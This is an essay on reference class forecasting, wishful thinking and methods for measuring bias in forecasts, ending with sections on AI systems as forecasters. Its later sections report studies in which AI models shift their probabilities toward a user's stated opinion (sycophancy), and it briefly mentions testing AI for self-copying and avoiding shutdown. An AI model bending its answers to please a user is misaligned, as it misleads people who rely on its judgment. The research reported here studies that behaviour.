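Rail planners built their forecasts from the details of each line and seldom started with the results of earlier lines. Reference class forecasting starts with those results. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, calculates how far each one missed its forecast, and places the new project within that spread. If rail lines have typically attracted 49 per cent of their forecast passengers, a forecast of 20,000 becomes a starting figure of 9,800, and the planner has to justify any higher number.

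The approach grew out of work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why people underestimate how long things will take. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* notes that people make this mistake less when they estimate somebody else's completion time. Past cases similarly help forecasters see their own plans as an outsider would.

Flyvbjerg recalls in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 because of his team's study of passenger and traffic forecasts. The best evidence for the method, however, concerns construction costs. The British Treasury made it compulsory for large projects in 2003, and Department for Transport guidance grouped transport schemes with similar risks of overrun. Each group had its own uplift, a percentage added to the estimated cost. For rail, a 40 per cent uplift gave an even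 chance of staying within budget, and a 68 per cent uplift cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average British overrun fell from 38 per cent before the rule to 5 per cent after it. The earlier figure comes from 50 large public projects of various kinds, and the later one from 39 transport projects, 35 of them roads. Because the two groups were not quite alike, Park added a comparison with 68 American transport projects whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead.

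| | Planners' stated chance of staying within budget | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, with reference classes | 50% | 62% |
| United States, without them | 70% | 53% |

The American planners were clearly overconfident. The British planners were slightly too cautious, though with 39 projects that could be chance. Individual British projects still ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. An uplift can correct an error that a whole class of projects shares, but it can't remove the variation between individual projects.

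Park also counted only finished projects. *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* (Moran and Shreedhar, 2024) describes an unfinished one, a British high-speed railway whose estimated cost rose from £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020. The government launched the project eight years after making reference classes compulsory.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles, most of which reported that the method improved estimates. But a long study of one Danish project found no improvement, and Iceland's road agency was already accurate enough not to need the method. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, using reference classes would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones.

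Sponsors who know an uplift is coming can lower their estimates to offset it. A sponsor who expects a railway to cost £1 billion can submit an estimate of £714 million, which a 40 per cent uplift raises back to about £1 billion. Flyvbjerg himself doubted that the method would achieve much where deception was the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it could if an independent body carried out the check.

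### Whether AI has a fair reference class

A reference class is useful only to the extent that its members resemble the new case. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a broad class mixes unlike projects and a narrow one contains too few to be reliable. Choosing a class is especially hard for AI. In the trial on AI risk, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Each starting point is a kind of reference class, and the choice between them largely determines the forecast.

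History has not been a reliable guide to AI's abilities in recent years. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* examines 38 short-term questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and specialists were equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress while overestimating improvements in climate technology. Correcting every technology forecast for the usual over-optimism would have made the AI forecasts worse.

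I think the objection that AI has no precedent is right about AI's future abilities but much weaker about the rest of an impact scenario. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station either, so cost estimators compare it with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. AI forecasters can ask how long hospitals took to adopt earlier diagnostic machines, or how often parliaments pass the kind of law a scenario needs. They can also use past forecasts as a reference class, for example by adjusting a company leader's promised date by how late such promises have usually been. To limit cherry-picking, an author can publish estimates from two reference classes, one of them chosen by an opponent.

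### What would change the forecast

Fresco and Keyes treated readers' disbelief as a sign that they were on the right track, and American utilities kept projecting growth at the old rate for years after it had ended. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down at the start which measure would change the forecast, at what threshold and by what date, and what the new probability would be. A statement such as "I will reconsider if progress slows" is too vague because it specifies none of these.

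Useful triggers are hard to find. Participants in the AI risk trial looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides. AI's economic effects in the next few years were not a strong test for either side, much as low unemployment in 2026 couldn't distinguish the slow view of AI from AI 2027.

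A forecaster whose trigger goes off is publicly embarrassed. To avoid that, they can choose an event that will almost certainly not happen, or one that both sides expect. The opponent should therefore say beforehand how likely they think the event is. If the two probabilities are close, the trigger is useless.

### An invented forecast of job losses

This example and its figures are invented. A country has 400,000 call-centre workers. In 2026, a campaigner for a tax on automation publishes a scenario that includes the claim "AI will halve call-centre employment by the end of 2032, so parliament must tax automation". A lobbyist for employers, who opposes the tax, agrees to help check the scenario.

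They label the first half of the sentence a forecast and the second a recommendation, and set the recommendation aside. Then they look for past cases. Of 30 office occupations where a major labour-saving technology was introduced, three lost half their jobs within six years, so they start with a figure of 10 per cent. The campaigner objects that older machines took over single tasks, whereas AI can handle a whole conversation. To see how much difference that makes, they break the forecast into four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

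| Step | Probability | Defensible range | Top of range / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 AI can handle most calls more cheaply than people | 0.9 | 0.85–0.95 | 1.1 |
| Most large employers then adopt it by 2031 | disputed | 0.3–0.8 | 2.7 |
| No new law saves the jobs | 0.8 | 0.7–0.9 | 1.3 |
| Employers halve their staff instead of offering more service | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.5 |

The third probability is the chance that no law saves enough jobs. It is based on a 40 per cent chance that parliament grants callers the right to speak to a person, and a 50 per cent chance that such a law would save enough jobs, which gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

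Adoption is the deciding assumption, because its range moves the answer most. The campaigner sets it at 0.8 and the lobbyist at 0.3:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.29, or 29 per cent

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.11, or 11 per cent.

The one disputed number changes the answer by a factor of 2.7, but even the campaigner's figure gives an answer too low to justify the word "will". If each of them had also chosen the end of the other three ranges that suited their case, the answers would have been 41 and 7 per cent.

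Next they reverse the moral sign, each asking whether the same evidence would convince them if it supported a conclusion with the opposite moral appeal. The campaigner's 0.8 rests on employers' announcements that they plan to use AI. If a software firm had cited those announcements to support a promise to free people from miserable work, the campaigner would have asked how many such plans get past a trial, and so lowers the figure to 0.65. The lobbyist's 0.3 rests on one survey in which customers said they disliked talking to machines. The lobbyist would not have accepted that survey as proof that a product the employers were selling would fail, and so raises the figure to 0.4. The campaigner's answer is now 23 per cent and the lobbyist's is 14 per cent. Real opponents may concede far less, as they did in the AI risk trial.

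Call-centre jobs could also move abroad, so the two agree on a 3 per cent chance that employment halves even if the chain of steps breaks. This brings their totals to 26 and 17 per cent, and they publish both. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives a reason for not averaging them, using the example of a die with one face that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and a single figure would not show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

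For some decisions, the remaining gap between the two estimates doesn't matter. If a retraining fund would prevent losses nine times its cost, the threshold from the reservoir formula is 10 per cent, and both estimates are above it. The tax needs a separate argument, including an estimate of the probability that it would save jobs.

Finally, they agree to check what share of large employers use AI for most of their calls at the end of 2028. If it is under 10 per cent, the campaigner will cut their adoption figure to 0.4, and if it is over 40 per cent, the lobbyist will raise theirs to 0.7.

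### When an accusation of bias replaces an argument

Critics can accuse a forecaster of bias to avoid addressing the forecast. One reader responding to the AI risk trial argued that people in AI safety had more reason to be biased than the superforecasters. If they were right about the danger, they would be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster had little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 or 3 per cent. The reader may be right, but didn't identify a faulty input to any forecast, and a critic on the other side could reply that superforecasters have built their reputations on expecting little to change.

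The research on cost overruns has the same problem. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports a dispute between Flyvbjerg and Peter Love, who studies construction projects. Love said that Flyvbjerg had "fooled many people" into blaming overruns on delusion or deception, and Flyvbjerg answered that research shows reference class forecasting works. This doesn't settle what causes overruns, because an uplift corrects a consistent error whether it came from lying, optimism or unexpectedly soft ground. Cantarelli and colleagues describe researchers who found no sign of optimism bias in a set of cost estimates and then attributed the errors to strategic misrepresentation, without clear evidence for that either.

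The checks avoid this trap as long as people apply them to inputs and reasoning. O'Toole wanted to defend the suburbs, but his objection about prices was correct. A motive is a good reason to examine an input, but it stops being relevant once someone has examined the input. Critics can also test their own suspicion by asking whether they would have looked for a motive if they had liked the forecast.

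Motives matter when outsiders have to take something on trust. If the head of an AI company says that unreleased models justify an early date, listeners can't inspect the models, so the speaker's shares in the company are a fair reason to give the statement less weight. Giving it less weight should only move listeners back towards what they believed before. Someone who thought the date 20 per cent likely before hearing the statement should still think it about 20 per cent likely if they ignore the statement completely, and has no reason to drop to 5 per cent.

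## Measuring the link between preference and forecast

The two people checking the call-centre forecast had to examine their own reasoning honestly. With a larger panel, an organiser can instead measure how strongly members' forecasts correlate with their preferences.

### Regressing forecasts on desirability

The organiser asks each member to estimate how likely an outcome is and to rate how desirable it would be, from −2 (very bad) through 0 (indifferent) to 2 (very good). A regression then fits a straight line relating the two answers.

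The line works better with log-odds than with probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50 per cent chance has log-odds of 0, an 80 per cent chance 1.39 and a 20 per cent chance −1.39. The correction shown earlier for expert panels subtracted 4 percentage points for each step of desirability, so it would have turned a very keen expert's answer of 5 per cent into −3 per cent. Log-odds avoid this problem because any value converts back to a possible probability. An answer of exactly 0 or 100 per cent has no finite log-odds, so the organiser has to treat it as, say, 1 or 99 per cent.

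Suppose that five members answer as follows (the figures are invented).

| Desirability | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20% | −1.39 |
| −1 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 1 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |

Because the ratings average zero, the slope is the sum of each rating times its log-odds, divided by the sum of the squared ratings:

(2.78 + 1.10 + 0 − 0.41 + 0) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 3.47 / 10 = 0.35.

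Each extra point of desirability therefore goes with odds about 1.4 times as high. At a rating of zero, the line passes through the average log-odds, −0.75, so the panel's forecast at indifference is a probability of 32 per cent.

The plain average of the five probabilities is 33 per cent, so the regression changes little. It matters more when a panel leans one way. If the average member rated the outcome 1.5, the same line would put the panel's typical forecast at about 44 per cent, and the organiser could also report 32 per cent, the line's estimate for an indifferent member. But if hardly anyone on the panel was close to indifferent, the 32 per cent would be a guess at what indifferent people would forecast.

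Real answers would also scatter much more. If people with the same rating typically differed by 1 in log-odds, the slope from five members would have a standard error of 0.32, so chance could easily produce a slope of 0.35. With 100 members spread evenly over the same ratings, the standard error would fall to 0.07.

### Other explanations for the slope

A positive slope shows that members who want the outcome more also think it more likely, but their wishes may not be the cause. Ecken and colleagues compared different developments, some of which may really have been more likely than others. Such differences in likelihood can't explain a slope among people who all forecast the same event.

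The slope could still be positive without any wishful thinking, because the members know different things. If the outcome is a cheap new battery, for example, the engineers on the panel may have seen promising tests. They would give high probabilities because of the tests, and want the battery to succeed because they work on it. Reverse causation could also produce a positive slope, as with the investor who bought shares in a battery maker. Members may also be imagining different products. A member who pictures a battery that never catches fire has in mind one that is both more desirable and easier to sell.

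A flat slope doesn't prove that wishes had no effect, either. The regression, like Ito's comparison of firms, can't detect the effect of a wish that everyone shares. Members who brace for disappointment could also cancel out the optimism of others.

Expert panels don't always show this link. In a Delphi study in *Futures*, Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues had experts vote for arguments about possible developments. The experts did not predict earlier dates for developments that got more votes for arguments calling them desirable, which surprised the researchers. Ecken's panels gave probabilities rather than dates, so the two results may not conflict.

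### Assigning the preference at random

Random assignment can separate the effect of wanting an outcome from the effects of knowledge and prior beliefs, because it doesn't depend on what forecasters know or believe. An organiser could promise a randomly chosen half of the panel a £50 donation to their favourite charity if a country meets its target for new homes, and promise the other half the same donation if it misses. If the first half gives a higher probability of the target being met, by more than chance would explain, the promised donation caused the difference. The card-game experiments described earlier worked in much the same way.

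Members also need a reason to report what they believe. One method is to offer a prize that the forecaster wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't, where p is their forecast. Someone who believes the event is 70 per cent likely would expect a 79 per cent chance of winning if they report 70 per cent, but a 75 per cent chance if they report 90. The organiser can toss a coin to decide whether to pay the donation or the prize, which stops people from using one payment to insure against losing the other.

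A £50 donation is a weak imitation of a career or a cause. Random framing might create a stronger preference. For example, half the panel reads that automating a port would end fatal accidents there, and the other half that it would close a town's largest employer. Everyone then forecasts whether the port will be automated by 2032 and rates how desirable that would be. Suppose that the group that read about accidents rates automation 1.5 points higher and gives log-odds 0.15 higher. The effect of desirability is then

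0.15 / 1.5 = 0.10 log-odds per point.

If the ordinary regression had given 0.35, more than two-thirds of that slope would have come from something other than wishes, and using it to correct forecasts would lower them too much. If a keen member rated the outcome 2 and gave it a 50 per cent chance, the corrected forecast should be 45 per cent, but the ordinary slope would lower it to 33 per cent.

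This calculation works only if the framing changes only what people want. A member who reads about fatal accidents may expect regulators to insist on automation, and one who reads about job losses may expect a strike. Either expectation would be a good reason to change a forecast.

An organiser who can't assign preferences can at least record them early. Members rate how much they want the outcome before they see a briefing, so the briefing can't have influenced their ratings. They forecast the outcome both before and after reading the briefing. If keen members' forecasts move further towards the outcome than reluctant members' forecasts, preferences may have affected how members read the briefing. This evidence is weaker than evidence from random assignment, because members' earlier beliefs may have shaped their ratings.

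### Good news and bad news of equal weight

Forecasts made before and after a briefing can also show whether people learn less from unwelcome news. The rule for updating odds given earlier becomes addition when written in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(chance of the news if the outcome is coming / chance of the news if it is not)

News that is twice as likely if the outcome is coming as if it is not adds 0.69 to the natural log of the odds, and news that is half as likely subtracts 0.69, so the two have equal weight. A fair forecaster who starts at 30 per cent would rise to 46 per cent after the good news or fall to 18 per cent after the bad. Anyone who measured these changes in percentage points would see a rise of 16 but a fall of only 12, and would wrongly suspect wishful thinking.

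The comparison also needs people who want opposite outcomes. Suppose supporters of a technology move their forecasts by 0.6 after a successful trial and by 0.4 after a failed one. They may do this because everybody finds success more striking. Preference is a poor explanation if opponents show the same pattern, but a good one if they move their forecasts by 0.4 after the success and 0.6 after the failure. The experiment on election forecasts with 811 people found a difference of this kind.

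Differences in people's starting probabilities can make a test for wishful thinking give a false result. For *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after people saw an AI's recommendation. People hardly moved when the recommendation confirmed an extreme belief, and moved much more when it contradicted one. Suppose supporters start at 90 per cent and opponents at 10. Good news would barely change the supporters' forecasts and bad news would change them much more, so supporters might seem to learn more from bad news even if they were wishful. Organisers should therefore compare people who start from similar probabilities.

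Distrust can look like wishful thinking too. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, models someone who only partly believes the description of a source. Suppose a source is said to report success two-thirds of the time when success is coming and one-third of the time when it isn't. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the source reports success or failure at random, those figures become 58 and 42 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, so the reader's log odds should move by 0.34 instead of 0.69. A reader who suspects deliberate deception might reasonably not move at all. Unwelcome news about a technology often comes from its opponents, so a fair test should use the same source for welcome and unwelcome news.

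### Comparing errors once the outcomes are known

After the target dates have passed, the organiser can compare the groups' signed errors. The signed error of a forecast is its probability minus the outcome, which is 100 per cent if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A group's average signed error is therefore its average probability minus the share of events that happened. Suppose supporters and opponents of a technology estimated the probability that it would reach each of 50 milestones, and it reached 40 per cent of them. The table shows three possible results.

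| What went wrong | Supporters' average forecast | Opponents' average forecast | Shared error | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone expected too much | 60% | 60% | +20 points | 0 |
| Each group leaned its own way | 50% | 30% | 0 | 20 points |
| Both | 65% | 45% | +15 points | 20 points |

The shared error is the average of the two groups' signed errors. When everyone expected too much, a critic who looked only at the supporters would blame their enthusiasm, although the opponents made the same mistake. When shared error and preference bias occurred together, the opponents missed by 5 points and the supporters by 25. The opponents look like the better forecasters only because their bias offset most of the shared error, as the importers' bias did in the yen forecasts.

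Fifty questions may provide far less evidence than they seem to. If r is the correlation between the errors on any two questions, then for estimating an average error,

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent questions is 50 / 25.5, or about 2. Adding another 450 similar questions would still leave it at about 2. The recent AI forecasts have this problem because one burst of progress settled many questions at once. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus weighted some questions to allow for linked outcomes. The weights made little difference, and the same ten systems came top without them, but the tournament covered subjects from petrol prices to elections, so its outcomes were probably less closely linked.

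Subtracting one group's forecasts from the other's removes the error they share, so the gap between the groups may rest on more evidence. It still doesn't rest on 50 independent observations, because a generally hopeful supporter will be hopeful on every question. Questions from different fields and years help more than extra questions about the same technology.

### AI forecasters as a second opinion

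An AI model owns no shares and has no career to protect, so it might seem a more impartial judge of forecasts. By late 2026, specialised AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer contest that ended in a statistical tie.

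Neither human nor AI forecasters are close to perfect. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on the institute's scale and the best AI 68.8. Always answering 50 per cent would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100. The human and AI scores are only roughly comparable, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones.

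Some AI systems may also be less independent than they look. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has explored whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mainly repackage prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment has a stake in human forecasting, but its objection matters here because an AI that copies a market would also copy any effect the bettors' hopes have on prices.

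Impact scenarios mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident would be if parliament passed a safety law. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

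Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and parliament is more willing to act when they are dangerous.

| Conditions | Chance that the law passes | Chance of an accident with the law | Chance of an accident without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk in both conditions. But if it passes, conditions are probably dangerous, so the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 per cent. If it doesn't pass, the chance is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per cent. A careless reader would conclude that the law causes accidents. According to Alexander, the institute is using a computer strategy game to test whether AI systems can tell the two questions apart, because researchers can reload a saved game and change one decision.

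Long-range forecasts have been tested even less, because tournament questions cover events a few months away. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast simulated series of numbers. The models' forecasts were largely rational one step ahead but showed biases like people's five steps ahead. These models are old. The researchers also told them more about the series in the one-step test, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

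The instructions given to an AI can also prejudge a long-range question. Metaculus tells its own systems that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible advice for a tournament in which two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions end in "no", but in a forecast of AI's effects by 2040 it builds in the sceptics' disputed view that the world usually changes slowly.

AI systems have also shared people's errors about AI itself, so comparing human forecasts with AI forecasts can't reveal those errors. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September.

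The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless launched a public dashboard in September on which several leading models estimate the risk of catastrophe. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) argues that the models could add something useful because human estimates vary so widely. But these forecasts involve both long horizons and AI progress, and good scores on elections and petrol prices are weak evidence that the models can handle either.

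### Does the AI repeat the user's view?

A user can influence an AI's forecast by giving an opinion. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six models, most of them small, for probabilities in three tasks, one of which was to forecast how a conversation would end. They compared answers given with no opinion, with a third person's opinion and with the user's own. The user's opinion raised the log-odds of the outcome the user expected by between 0.15, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 1.16, for the smallest Llama model. Those shifts would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 54 and 76 per cent respectively. For every model, the user's opinion had more influence than the same opinion from a third person.

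Some of this is reasonable, since a user's opinion can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested newer models on factual questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference, so a tendency to please the user is unlikely to be the main cause.

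The model that deferred least to users was therefore also the slowest to accept good evidence. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced both deference and acceptance of good evidence. For forecasting, it is safer to leave an opinion out of the prompt than to state it and ask the AI to ignore it. Users can also steer the answer through the background they supply. Someone who pastes in five hopeful articles has selected the evidence as a wishful forecaster would.

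### Leanings from training

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for leanings that don't depend on the user. They asked 16 models for the chance of success in 60 everyday situations and, separately, for the chance of failure. They scored each model with

skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure).

Fourteen models had a positive skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. But they calculate skew by adding a model's probabilities for success and failure and subtracting 100. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an optimistic model that answers 80 per cent for success and 20 per cent for failure has a skew of zero. A model that answers 60 per cent for both has a skew of +20, although it overestimates failure as much as success. The study shows that most of the models gave too much probability to whichever outcome the question named, but not that they were optimistic.

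The finding is still useful because it means the wording of a question can change the forecast. Training a base model to be a chat assistant also changed the skew, which rose in all four Llama pairs and fell in all five Qwen pairs. The skew disappeared when the question stated the true rate, much as people's wishes had little effect when they knew the odds.

Two studies of language models' political leanings are harder to apply to forecasting because they measured what models support rather than what they expect to happen. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that models tended to be left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-conservative parties. But *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Joel P., 2026) found that models' answers to political questionnaires didn't predict how they would vote in 48 real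 Swiss referendums. In the referendums, the models agreed most with centrist parties, and two of them voted against 83 to 94 per cent of proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A model that opposes most changes might also underestimate how often they happen, but neither study tested that.

The companies that train the models also have interests, which could bias the models' forecasts. Harford points out that people often make predictions to shape the future, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems. The concern is greatest for forecasts of how soon AI will transform the economy, because they affect what those companies are worth. This bias remains a suspicion, since none of these studies compared models' forecasts with their makers' interests.

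### Asking with opposite preferences

Random assignment is difficult with people but takes little effort with an AI, because a user can ask the same question again in a new conversation. The user asks once with no stated preference, once after saying that they hope for the outcome and once after saying that they dread it. In each version, the user asks separately for the percentage chance that the event will happen and the chance that it won't. Averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second reduces the effect of wording. Invented results might look like this.

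| Stated preference | Chance that it happens | Chance that it doesn't | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 64% | 39% |
| Hope | 48% | 58% | 45% |
| Dread | 38% | 68% | 35% |

The gap between 45 and 35 per cent is 0.42 in log-odds. If hope is rated 2 and dread −2, that is about 0.10 per point, the same as in the invented port experiment. The questions differed only in the stated preference, so the preference caused the gap, apart from random variation. Models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so the user should repeat each version perhaps ten times. The user should also turn off any memory of past conversations, which could reveal their real preference to the model.

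The wording should express a wish without hinting at a belief. "I hope this happens" may suggest that the user has reason to expect it, whereas "this would ruin my business" gives less indication of its chances. If the gap is small, the user's stated wish had little effect on the answer. The model could still have a leaning of its own, which the gap would not reveal because it would move all three forecasts equally. Asking models from several companies may expose such a leaning if their training differs, but not if they all learned it from the same books and websites.
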